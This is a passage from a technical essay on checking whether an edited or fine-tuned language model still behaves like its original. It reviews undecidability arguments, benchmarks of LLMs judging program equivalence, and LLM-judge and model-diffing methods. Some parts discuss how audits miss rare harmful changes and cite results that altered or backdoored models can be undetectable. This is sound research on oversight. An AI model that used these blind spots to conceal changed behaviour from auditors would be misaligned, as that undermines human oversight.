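These networks are far smaller than language models. The standard collision-avoidance network in this field has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. An eight-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, has about 600,000 times as many weights. The proofs for images also cover only small alterations of particular images. To cover larger regions of input, Teuber, Kern and colleagues required agreement only where the reference network is confident of its answer. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff produced 77 such guarantees and α,β-CROWN produced 18. Some of these guarantees are very weak because they apply only where the reference network's confidence is at least 99.99999%.

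Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the requirement in another way in *SimCert*. They object that a pass/fail proof treats a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs the same as one that deviates on 10%. Their tool certifies that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a stated share of an input region. This is closer to what a language-model developer wants, but the tool measures that share under a simple distribution, such as a uniform one, rather than by how often users send each input. Li and colleagues tested it on collision avoidance, handwritten digits and small colour photographs, so benchmarks in 2026 are still modest. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification.

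### Agents with unlimited memory and steps

The argument that equivalence is decidable for deployed models assumes that the text has a maximum length. An agent, a language model that acts in a loop and can use tools, may get around that limit by writing notes to files and reading them back later. Each call to the model is still a finite computation, but the system as a whole may not be. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation a program can, if nothing limits how much they write. An agent with unlimited files can do the same with a short context.

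The construction for programs that always stop then also works for agents. After every task, the changed agent runs one more step of an arbitrary program M and saves M's state in a file. If M ever stops, the agent begins to answer differently. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every M, whether the changed agent always behaves like the reference agent.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show how the difficulty rises with the number of steps. They take a network at most four units wide, feed its output back in as its next input, and repeat. They then ask whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a target region. The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

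- If the size of the problem grows in step with the limit, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, the question is NEXP-complete, which is far harder, because thirty binary digits are enough to allow a billion steps.
- With no limit, the question is undecidable.

This question concerns reaching a target, not equivalence. It also assumes exact arithmetic, because the network again stores its memory in the digits of its numbers. Real agents have finite disks and budgets, so strictly speaking their equivalence is decidable too. But a claim that two agents will behave alike however long they run ignores those limits. A developer can avoid the problem by claiming less, for example that the agents match over the first 200 steps of a task with a fixed amount of storage.

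### From undecidability to the judge

One argument against certification is that equivalence is undecidable, so no judge can certify it. Several writers have made similar arguments about AI in general. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo, Soma and Castro, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial condition on its outputs. It concludes that developers should build systems from components already proved to be aligned, and guarantee that the systems always stop, instead of checking arbitrary models afterwards. Versions from 2026 extend the argument to the governance of AI behaviour and to a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

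Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide whether a superintelligent machine is safely contained. Fox replied that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle such questions. This objection has some force for traits such as being moral, which may depend on more than the function a machine computes. It doesn't apply to equivalence, which meets both conditions of the theorem, so if the inference about judges fails, it must fail for another reason.

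Melo and colleagues accept that proofs are possible for particular systems, even though no method covers every system. Undecidability therefore doesn't imply that nobody can certify a particular model. Their requirement that systems always stop would not make a general method for checking equivalence possible, because equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always stop. Such a method would need a fixed limit on inputs and steps.

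The trilemma is more useful because it requires choosing which property to give up. A certificate needs soundness, or at least a known rate of false acceptance, but it can do without completeness. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange interpret their undecidability theorem in the same way, as ruling out automatic methods that are both sound and complete for a whole class of transformers but leaving room for incomplete ones.

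The inference also fails because the theorem concerns a method that must be right about all pairs, while the developer has one pair. For any single pair, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either a program that prints "same" or one that prints "different" is correct, though this doesn't help anyone find out which. Even for a single pair, the right answer may be unprovable. One example is a program that returns 1 if its input encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard mathematics and 0 otherwise, paired with a program that always returns 0. If standard mathematics is consistent, the two are equivalent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that their equivalence cannot be proved within standard mathematics. Nothing suggests that correcting a few facts in a language model produces a pair like that.

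Deployed models are also bounded. No one can prove two chatbots exactly equivalent today because the calculation requires too much computation, but better methods can reduce the amount needed. A proof of undecidability would have ruled out a general method permanently.

The developer also usually knows how the changed model was made. The hard pairs in the proofs come from someone hiding an arbitrary program M inside one of the two models. If a developer instead puts a filter in front of an unchanged model to refuse any prompt that mentions Harry Potter, the result is exactly equivalent to the original on all other prompts, and the proof takes one line. The method of Jeong and colleagues changes one matrix in one layer. For any given text, both versions compute the same values before that matrix, so a proof would only have to follow the difference through the later layers. That is still too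 hard for large models, and fine-tuning that alters every weight leaves even less shared computation for a proof to use. An outside auditor may also have no reason to trust the developer's account of the procedure, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can distinguish some altered models from clean ones.

Exact equivalence is undecidable because it must hold for every prompt, including those that nobody sends, but most developers don't need to claim that much. They could claim instead that the average total variation distance between the two models is small when prompts come from a stated distribution. If both models are sure to finish their answers, an algorithm can estimate this average to any desired accuracy, even if prompts can be of any length. Some finite set of prompts has at least 99.9% of the distribution's probability, so the rest can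 change the average by at most 0.001. The same reasoning applies to the possible answers to each prompt.

The limit on a judge that reads outputs has little to do with Rice's theorem. In the earlier example, the developer gives a judge 1,000 pairs of answers from the assistant and its predecessor. Two versions of the changed assistant could give the same answers to those 1,000 prompts even though one of them gives a dangerous answer to some other prompt. The judge would receive the same text in both cases, so even a judge that never made a mistake and could solve the halting problem would have no basis for treating the two versions differently. This would be true even if deciding equivalence from the weights were easy. The chance of missing such a difference depends on how rare it is and how many prompts the developer draws. An equivalence classifier, by contrast, reads both programs in full,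 so it has all the information it needs, and Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

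## How well trained models decide whether two programs are equivalent

Rice's theorem implies that every equivalence classifier makes mistakes, but how many it makes on ordinary code is an empirical question. Software engineers have been measuring this for more than a decade.

### Clone detectors before 2025

Programmers call two pieces of code clones if they do the same job. Most research on trained clone detectors used BigCloneBench, a 2014 collection of Java code. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) explains that the benchmark's makers drew up a list of jobs, searched a large body of open-source code for candidates, and had people check which candidates did each job. The result was 6.2 million clone pairs and 258,000 non-clone pairs, so a detector that always answered "clone" would be right on 96% of them.

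*A Neural Network Architecture for Program Understanding Inspired by Human Behaviors* (2022) called detectors' results on a standard test drawn from this collection "incredibly high" and so introduced a harder test, in which none of the jobs had appeared in training. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (2022) found that one popular model's F1 score fell significantly on other snippets and other jobs from the same collection. F1 combines the share of clones that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are right.

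The survey *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) gives part of the explanation. Clone pairs in BigCloneBench typically share variable and function names, and the other pairs don't, so a detector can score well by comparing names. BigCloneBench also leaves some true clones unlabelled. Newer detectors still had the problem in 2025, when six leading ones did significantly worse on tasks absent from their training.

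Most of this is now out of date. It also concerns whether two programs are clones, which is a looser relation than equivalence. Two functions that copy a file count as clones even if only one overwrites an existing file. But it shows that a high test score can come from a feature unrelated to what the code does.

### Tests of strict equivalence

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, asked 19 language models whether two programs produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. Their 2,400 pairs fall into six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Nobody can run two programs on every input, so the pairs in *EquiBench* get their labels from the way the researchers made them:

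- For C programs, a tool deleted a piece of code. The pair is equivalent if that code could never have had an effect.
- For graphics processors (GPUs), a compiler wrote the same calculation in two ways. The inequivalent pairs combine two different calculations.
- For assembly code, an optimiser searched for a better version of a program. It then either verified that the two were equivalent or found a test on which they differed.
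- The Python pairs come from programming contests, where the organisers' tests had accepted both solutions or rejected one. In some pairs, a tool also renamed the variables.

The contest labels are the least certain, because a wrong solution can pass a contest's tests. The definition of equivalence also varies a little. For example, GPU programs count as equivalent if their outputs differ only by rounding errors.

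| Category | Best accuracy | Mean of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPU programs | 63.8% | 53.4% |
| C programs with code deleted | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| Assembly code | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Python, renamed variables and different algorithms | 88.5% | 68.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| Python, renamed variables | 96.5% | 78.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the average model did no better than chance on the C programs. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall accuracy, 82.3%. In the first version of the paper, which did not include o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best overall accuracy was 78.0%, and the best scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%.

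The newest models in this comparison date from April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But training a model on equivalence doesn't necessarily help it with all kinds of programs. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that training on pairs of Haskell programs gave weak or negligible gains on the C, GPU and assembly pairs, whose languages are very different from Haskell.

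### Rewrites and near-copies

Models were more likely to judge two programs equivalent when the programs looked alike. They therefore recognised more of the equivalent pairs that looked alike, but also missed more of the differences between inequivalent programs that looked alike. Wei and colleagues measured how alike the programs looked with Moss, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism.

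Large structural changes therefore pushed the verdicts towards "inequivalent". GPT-4o recognised none of the 200 equivalent GPU pairs. It was right on 99% of the inequivalent pairs, but each combined two different calculations, and always answering "inequivalent" would have scored 100% on them. *QuantumSemEval* (Mondal) reports the same pattern for 13 models on 260 pairs of quantum programs. The models reliably detected inequivalent pairs but had much more trouble recognising equivalent ones.

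When two programs are nearly identical, a model can make the opposite mistake and call them equivalent when they are not. A GPU runs many threads at once, and some programs need an instruction that makes each thread wait for the others. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged one pair of GPU programs equivalent. Wei and colleagues then deleted one waiting instruction, so that a thread could read data before another had finished writing it. The model still answered "equivalent", and did so again when they deleted a different one. After a hint that such instructions were missing, it got both cases right and explained the fault accurately, so its earlier errors were not due to a lack of knowledge.

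Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026) tested near-copies on a larger scale in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. Their benchmark, CETBench, applies one to five small changes to pairs of Python contest solutions. Every kind of change has a harmless version and a faulty one. For example, one change negates the condition of an if statement. The harmless version also swaps the two branches, which preserves the behaviour, while the faulty version leaves them in place. The researchers ran the contest's tests to confirm that each change had the intended effect.

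Some pairs began as two identical copies of one program, and the models judged almost all of these equivalent before any change. After a faulty change, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, detected the difference in only 30.5% of pairs. GPT-4o detected it in 81.0% and GPT-5.1 in 93.0%, so even GPT-5.1 falsely accepted 7%. Some faults were easy to spot, such as a variable renamed in one place but not in another. When Oza and colleagues left out renaming, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 75.5%.

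| Source | Model | Kind of pair | Equivalent pairs recognised | Differing pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPU programs | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | o3-mini | GPU programs | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| Oza and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | two solutions to one problem, then changed | 54.8% | 92.6% |
| Oza and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | two copies, then changed | 90.5% | 93.0% |
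| Oza and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | two copies, then changed | 98.0% | 30.5% |

The conclusion that simple changes cause a large drop in accuracy fits the small models better than the large ones. With equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally, Qwen's overall accuracy fell from 80.6% to 69.2%, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 84.7% to 83.9%. GPT-5.1's main weakness, present before any change, was that it often failed to recognise that two different algorithms solved the same problem.

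Fine-tuning helped the small models. After training on a mixture of changed and unchanged pairs, Qwen detected 82.7% of the faulty copies. ASTNN, a clone detector from 2019, stayed close to chance even after training on changed pairs.

Engineers face the problem of near-copies in mutation testing, which checks how good a program's tests are. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool plants small faults in a program to produce many slightly different versions, called mutants, and the engineer counts how many fail at least one test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. If the tests catch 80 of 100 mutants, and ten of the remaining 20 are equivalent to the original, the tests have caught 80 of the 90 real faults, or 89%. But the engineer will record 80% unless someone identifies the equivalent mutants.

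Every mutant looks almost identical to its original, so a classifier that goes by appearance can't tell which mutants are equivalent. Engineers have tried compiler optimisation, symbolic reasoning, trained classifiers and, more recently, language models. The compiler method translates both versions into optimised machine code and checks whether the results are identical. It misses many equivalent mutants, but when it finds one, the verdict depends on the compiler being correct rather than on anyone's judgement.

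### What a high score can hide

The better models now judge the equivalence of short programs almost perfectly. Saghatchian and colleagues took 418 introductory Python exercises and applied up to five changes to each, choosing from four kinds that alter behaviour and five that preserve it. They tested five models on 4,500 of the resulting pairs, half of them equivalent. For the inequivalent pairs, they also gave the models a list of all nine kinds of change and asked which one caused the difference. In a third task, the models had to list every change in order.

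| Model | Correct verdict | Named the responsible change | Listed every change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% | 26.82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% | 39.27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% | 25.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% | 3.09% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% | 19.96% |

Mistral-Small-24B usually detected when two programs differed, but identified the cause only about half the time. The third column of scores is less relevant, because deciding whether two programs match doesn't require reconstructing how either was produced.

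For the 99.69% score, a pair counted as equivalent if every change was of a harmless kind and the exercise's tests still passed, which doesn't prove equivalence. The "inequivalent" labels are certain, because at least one test failed. But by requiring a failed test, the researchers dropped every difference that the tests didn't catch, and those might have been the hardest for a model to notice. The score also depended on the prompt. Without an instruction to reason step by step, Qwen3-235B was right on 88.02% of pairs, and on only 79.33% of those with five changes. Wei and colleagues, who used harder programs, had found that such instructions barely helped the models they tried.

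GPT-4.1-nano's 55.49% is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. It reported 99.33% of the real differences (sensitivity) but identified only 11.64% of the real matches (specificity), because it answered "no", meaning not equivalent, to almost every pair. The answer to the one worked example in the prompt was also "no", but removing the example raised specificity only to 31.16%.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of equivalent and inequivalent pairs. With the same two error rates, the model would have been right about 12.5% of the time if 99% of the pairs had been equivalent, and more than 98% of the time if 99% had been inequivalent.

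A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Oza and colleagues read models' explanations for pairs of programs that used different valid algorithms and contained a planted fault. In many cases, the model correctly answered "no" but blamed the harmless difference between the algorithms and missed the fault. GPT-5.1 called 92.6% of these pairs different, but it also called 45.2% of the corresponding pairs different when the changes were harmless, so some of its correct answers probably came from the same mistake.

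### A correct verdict with a gap in the argument

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, work through an example with two much stronger models. Programs draw the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, by giving each pixel two numbers, cx and cy, and repeating a calculation that starts from x = 0 and y = 0:

new x = x² − y² + cx

new y = 2xy + cy

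The calculation stops when x² + y² reaches a bound or after a maximum number of steps. The program adds the number of steps to a running total and moves on to the next pixel.

Wang and colleagues compare an ordinary version of this program with a faster one. The faster version stores x² and y² for reuse and computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². The two versions also reset x and y to zero at different moments. The ordinary version resets them at the end of a pixel, if another pixel follows, while the faster version resets them at the start of the next pixel.

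The researchers collected three answers each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All six answers were "equivalent", which is correct. But one of Opus's arguments stated that x and y are the same in both programs at the start of every iteration of the outer loop over pixels. A row of two pixels is a counterexample. The first pixel has cx = 1 and the second has cx = 2, with cy = 0 for both, at most three steps per pixel and a bound of 100. Then x takes the values 1, 2 and 5 on the first pixel, and 2, 6 and 38 on the second.

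| Moment | Ordinary version (x, y) | Faster version (x, y) | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pixel | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Between the pixels | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | 3 |
| After the second pixel | (38, 0) | (38, 0) | 6 |

Between pixels, the faster version still holds the old value of x. This is harmless, because it resets x before using it again. But the argument needed a statement that holds on every round of the loop, and the one it used doesn't. A correct statement would say that both versions hold zeros before the first pixel, that only the ordinary version must hold zeros between pixels, and that their values agree after the last pixel.

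GPT-6.1 Sol's argument contained no such false statement. Its claim that each pixel starts from zero in both versions is true once both have done their resets. But its induction from one pixel to the next was missing a step, because it left out how the two versions relate in between. A reader who only wanted the verdict would have no reason to notice either problem, and making sure the verdict was right would have required rebuilding the proof.

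### Proofs that a program can check

To avoid this, Wang and colleagues had models write their arguments in a form that software can check. The model divides the two programs into corresponding fragments and states how the variables are related before and after each pair runs. A checker tests whether the pieces fit together. The model may leave a claim unproved as an explicit assumption, which a solver then tries to confirm or refute.

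The researchers tested five models on 100 pairs of programs in each of two invented languages. One language uses unfamiliar symbols for operations such as addition. The other uses them too, and reverses the meaning of conditions in if statements and loops. Every model judged at least 66% of the pairs correctly in each language. The checker accepted between 36% and 94% of each model's first attempts at a proof.

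All the pairs were equivalent, so the verdict scores measure only how well the models recognise equivalent programs. A model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The share of proofs accepted is more informative because such a model could not have written them, but it also depends on whether the proof is well formed, not just on reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts were malformed in 58 of 200 cases, against one for GPT-6.1 Sol. When models could revise their proofs using the checker's error reports, the share accepted rose from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus and from 56.4% to about 80% across all five models.

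An accepted proof may still rely heavily on the solver. On the 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna had accepted proofs, unproved assumptions covered 6.61% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.62% in Luna's. The solver is also limited because it follows each loop for only a bounded number of repetitions.

In a separate test, each model judged individual claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with the solver 98.82% of the time, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims the solver refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. This false acceptance rate matters more for certification than the overall agreement rate.

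In a harder test, *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) paired 200 programs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with programs that an automated search had found for the same sequences of whole numbers. Models were asked to prove each pair equivalent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the 200, and the best of the six models proved three. One-line scripts of standard proof commands proved 21, including 13 that no model proved.

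It is easy to read too much into this result. The models had a single attempt and no feedback from Lean, and some of the reference proofs run to hundreds of lines. The six models were also mostly small or open, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written one program in every pair, so under these conditions, being able to write a correct program didn't enable it to prove what the program does.

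*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) finds that when engineers check chip designs before manufacture, language models are most useful for searching, interpreting specifications and running tools, while simulators and formal provers supply the evidence of correctness. The survey adds that passing a tool's checks isn't enough if those checks fail to capture what the designer wanted.

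### From programs to models

An LLM judge that compares answers faces some of the same difficulties. If the two models always pick their most probable token, the edited model may repeat the reference model's answer word for word except for changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. The judge may miss this change because the answers are nearly identical, like the GPU program with and without its waiting instruction. If the models instead sample tokens at random, they may give the same advice in different words, much as two algorithms can solve the same problem, and the judge may report a difference that isn't there.

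Suppose that, of the developer's 1,000 pairs of answers from the assistant and its predecessor, 990 really match and ten differ. A judge with GPT-4.1-nano's error rates would call about 885 pairs different, which the developer would immediately recognize as wrong. A judge with the small Qwen model's rates on changed copies would call only about 23 pairs different, but it would miss seven of the ten real differences. These rates come from programs, and a judge's rates on answers may be very different. The example shows only that the developer needs to know both how often a judge misses real differences and how often it flags matching pairs, because the worse judge can produce a reassuring total.

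Poor reasons are also a problem for judges, especially when the verdict is "same". Anyone can confirm a verdict of "different" that quotes the two doses by looking at the answers. A verdict of "same" has no comparable evidence to quote, and a fluent explanation for it may have a gap like the one in the Mandelbrot argument.

In other respects the tasks differ. A classifier deciding whether two programs are equivalent has to work out what they would do on inputs nobody has tried, while a judge comparing two answers has both texts in full and only has to understand them. Poor scores on GPU programs are therefore weak evidence that judges will misread pairs of answers. Good scores on programs are not much stronger evidence that judges will read them well, because program equivalence has an exact definition, whereas whether two answers give "the same advice" depends on the instructions and sometimes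 on medical or legal knowledge.

The larger difference is that a correct verdict from an equivalence classifier applies to every input, whereas a judge compares one pair of answers to one prompt, so the developer has to infer from a sample how the models compare on other prompts. A true counterpart to the classifier would take both models' weights as input, and none of these studies tested one.

These results give a developer good reason to test a judge on both near-copies and rewordings, and to measure its two error rates separately. The developer would have to measure those rates on pairs of answers like those the judge will read, because results on programs don't supply them. The results also don't support the argument that judges can't certify models because classifiers do badly on programs. That argument was stronger in early 2025, when the best model in *EquiBench* was right on 78%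 of pairs, than in late 2026, when GPT-6.1 Sol recognised all 200 equivalent pairs in an unfamiliar notation and had 94% of its first proofs accepted.

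## How to have a judge compare two models

A developer can use a judge to compare two models in three ways. The judge can read both models' answers to a prompt and say whether the answers are the same. It can grade each answer separately, and the developer can compare the models' scores. Or it can describe how the models seem to differ, and the developer can test whether that description tells them apart on new prompts. A changed model can pass under one design and fail under another, so the developer has to choose a design that tests the specific claim they want to make.

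### Asking whether two answers are the same

The developer whose assistant has unlearned a book series uses the simplest design, in which the judge labels each pair of answers "same" or "different". *CorpusQA* (2026) gives typical instructions. The judge receives a problem and two answers, and must decide, without solving the problem itself, whether the answers have the same value or meaning even if their form differs. It explains its decision and then answers yes or no.

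A language model can recognise that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" mean the same thing in context, though they share no words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which gives this example, also compared a small judge with one about 60 times larger and found that their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The small judge was usually stricter and rejected rewordings that weren't obvious. In an equivalence check, this strictness causes false alarms, which are less dangerous than false acceptances.

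The design suits a certificate because it produces a rate and a person can check part of the judge's work. If the judge labels 30 of 1,000 pairs "different", the developer can read all 30. But sameness of meaning comes in degrees. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge scored lists of five answers by how the answers grouped in meaning. For 66 of 100 lists, its score matched the one two experts had agreed on, and for 91 it was within one point. A one-point error matters little in a score, but it can turn "same" into "different" in a yes/no verdict. The instructions therefore have to specify what counts as a difference, such as a changed fact, a changed recommendation or a new refusal, and what doesn't, such as length.

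### Grading each model's answers separately

Many evaluations ask the judge which of two answers is better and allow a tie, which is a poor substitute for asking whether the answers are the same. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that followed every formatting instruction and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge had to consider only whether the answers followed the instructions, so every pair should have been a tie. Four open models called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs. When the same models scored each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of pairs.

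Stricter instructions can reduce these false preferences, but they can also make a judge miss real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, preferred one of the two in 26% of its verdicts. A stricter prompt reduced that to zero, but when one answer did meet an extra requirement, the judge recognised it as better in 50% of cases, down from 94%.

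Grading each answer separately avoids the forced choice and gives the difference in average scores needed to test equivalence within a margin. It is also less affected by irrelevant features. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues added one of the three styles to the answer a judge had originally rejected. This reversed about 35% of side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

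That resistance comes partly from a lack of sensitivity. Two answers that recommend different doses can both get 9 out of 10 for clarity. Equal averages can also hide changes that cancel out, but the developer can detect these by keeping the scores for each prompt and looking at the spread of the differences.

### Describing a difference and testing the description

Both of these designs detect only the differences that their instructions cover. A developer who doesn't know what to look for can have a language model propose the differences. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and suggest scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models then compared new pairs on each scale. The system dropped scales on which the judges agreed too little or the models barely differed, and looked for new scales in the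 pairs that the remaining ones misclassified. On real conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the scales predicted which model had written which answer with 80% accuracy.

VibeCheck can miss differences that its own language model is bad at detecting. When Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare GPT-3.5's answers with human ones, VibeCheck found most of the differences that human readers had listed, but it missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts.

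The method of Pope and colleagues, which found the side effects of distillation and editing, adds a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. Software groups the prompts by topic, so that each comparison concerns similar prompts.
2. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. The researchers set some prompts aside for testing. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test could include near-copies of answers already used.
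4. For each topic, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes in at most about 100 words how their content differs.
5. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, receives the description and one of the answers set aside. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first model.
6. A test determines whether these ratings separate the two models better than chance would.

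The measure of separation is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" after the graph from which statisticians first calculated it. Take every possible pair of one answer from the reference model and one from the changed model. Then:

AUC = share of pairs in which the reference's answer has the higher rating, with each tie counting as half

Suppose the judge rates three reference answers 80, 60 and 40, and three answers from the changed model 70, 30 and 20. The reference answer has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The AUC would average 0.5 if the ratings were unrelated to which model wrote the answer, and it would be 1 if every reference answer were rated above every answer from the changed model.

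With only a few answers, an AUC of 0.78 could be luck. The Mann–Whitney test calculates the p-value, which is the chance of an AUC at least this high if the ratings didn't depend on the model. If they didn't, the AUC for N ratings, half for each model, would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3N), or 0.03 for 400 ratings.

Testing many descriptions creates another problem. If the developer accepted every p-value below 0.05, about seven of 135 useless descriptions would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

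p ≤ 0.05 × (its rank ÷ number of descriptions)

The procedure accepts that description and every one ranked before it. If it accepts only one of 135 descriptions, that description's p-value must be below 0.0004, but if it accepts 41, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.015. The procedure keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions at or below 5%.

### What the tested descriptions revealed

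Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had created. They told a Gemini model to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in acquiring power, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They did this for 36 traits, each time using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one description named the injected trait.

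However, only 65% of the topics produced such a description. For the others, the description usually separated the models by a related but vaguer trait. A description that passes is therefore good evidence that the models differ, but it may not identify the main difference. The experiment was also fairly easy, because an instruction to play a character can affect almost every answer.

The three real changes were harder to detect. Pope and colleagues used three sets of prompts. The persona prompts are questions about whether the model would say a given statement about values or personality. The BOLD prompts are the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, which the model completes. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

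| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The descriptions showed changes in both how the distilled model argued and what it agreed with. On prompts about narcissism, its probability of agreeing with the statements rose by only 0.04. Yet a description reached an AUC of 0.90 because the distilled model analysed the statements step by step, while the original bluntly accepted or rejected them and often told anecdotes.

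The ten edits used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a fact directly into a model's weights. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, so the edits had worked by the usual measure. The yes/no questionnaire did not detect the side effects because it compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, which shifted by about 0.015 on average. On one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, the original model listed film and television roles, while the edited model described the same people as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination, often connected with the Soviet Union or Albania. A description of this difference had an AUC of 0.88 on its own topic but 0.56 on the others, so the drift took different forms on different topics.

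The Harry Potter model shows that the choice of prompts can decide the verdict. A developer who used only the persona prompts would have found no difference in 135 attempts. Each description in that test received 400 ratings, twice as many as for the edited model, so the test wasn't smaller than the others. But on BOLD, only about ten of 50 descriptions passed, because the blanks and factual errors appeared in sentences about religious denominations, actors and careers. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's recall of facts about named people and institutions, which questions about values don't test.

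The descriptions that passed on BOLD had a mean AUC of 0.59. This may sound negligible, but it sets a minimum for the total variation distance between the models. If d is the average distance on a group of prompts, no judge that rates single answers can achieve an expected AUC above:

½ + d − d²/2

An AUC of 0.59 therefore requires an average distance of at least 0.09, well above a tolerance of 0.02. The true minimum may be a little lower, because the average includes only descriptions that passed, and some of those passed partly by luck. A low AUC doesn't show that the models are close, because a bad description or a weak judge can also produce one.

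The results also depended on the judge. For the Harry Potter model, about ten descriptions across all three sets passed with Qwen as the judge, but only one passed when Pope and colleagues used a small Gemini model and two when they used GPT-5-nano. With all three judges, distillation showed the largest change and unlearning the smallest, but a developer using one of the weaker judges could easily have missed the effect of unlearning.

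The method is also likely to miss rare differences. If the changed model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a sample of 20 answers has only an 18% chance of including one. Even a perfect description of the difference would fail the test, because only about two of the 200 test answers would show the behaviour. This design is better at finding unexpected differences than at certifying that there are none. It is cheap, at about nine cents per description.

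Some methods compare models without sampling answers. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) had two models assign probabilities to the same 80 million words of existing text. They grouped the words by context and by how well each model predicted them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the groups in which one model did clearly better. The method could distinguish models whose average prediction quality was nearly identical. It found, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling. It needs access to the models' probabilities, and it measures how well they predict other people's text, which may differ from what they would write.

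Other researchers compare internal features of the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such methods can also produce false differences, because fine-tuning may change only how a model represents a feature it already had.

### Choosing the prompts

A developer should start with prompts from ordinary use, because they show how often users would encounter a difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to compare a small Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Using 1,000 prompts, they found that the copy gave unethical or dangerous advice. On 500 new prompts, the judge found this behaviour in only 17 pairs of responses (3.4%), but attributed it to the right model every time.

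Kempf and colleagues could detect such a rare behaviour partly because their judge read both answers side by side and could say that neither showed it. When the judge did attribute the behaviour to one of the models, it was right 17 times out of 17, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the judge had rated answers one at a time, the same behaviour would have raised the AUC to only about 0.52.

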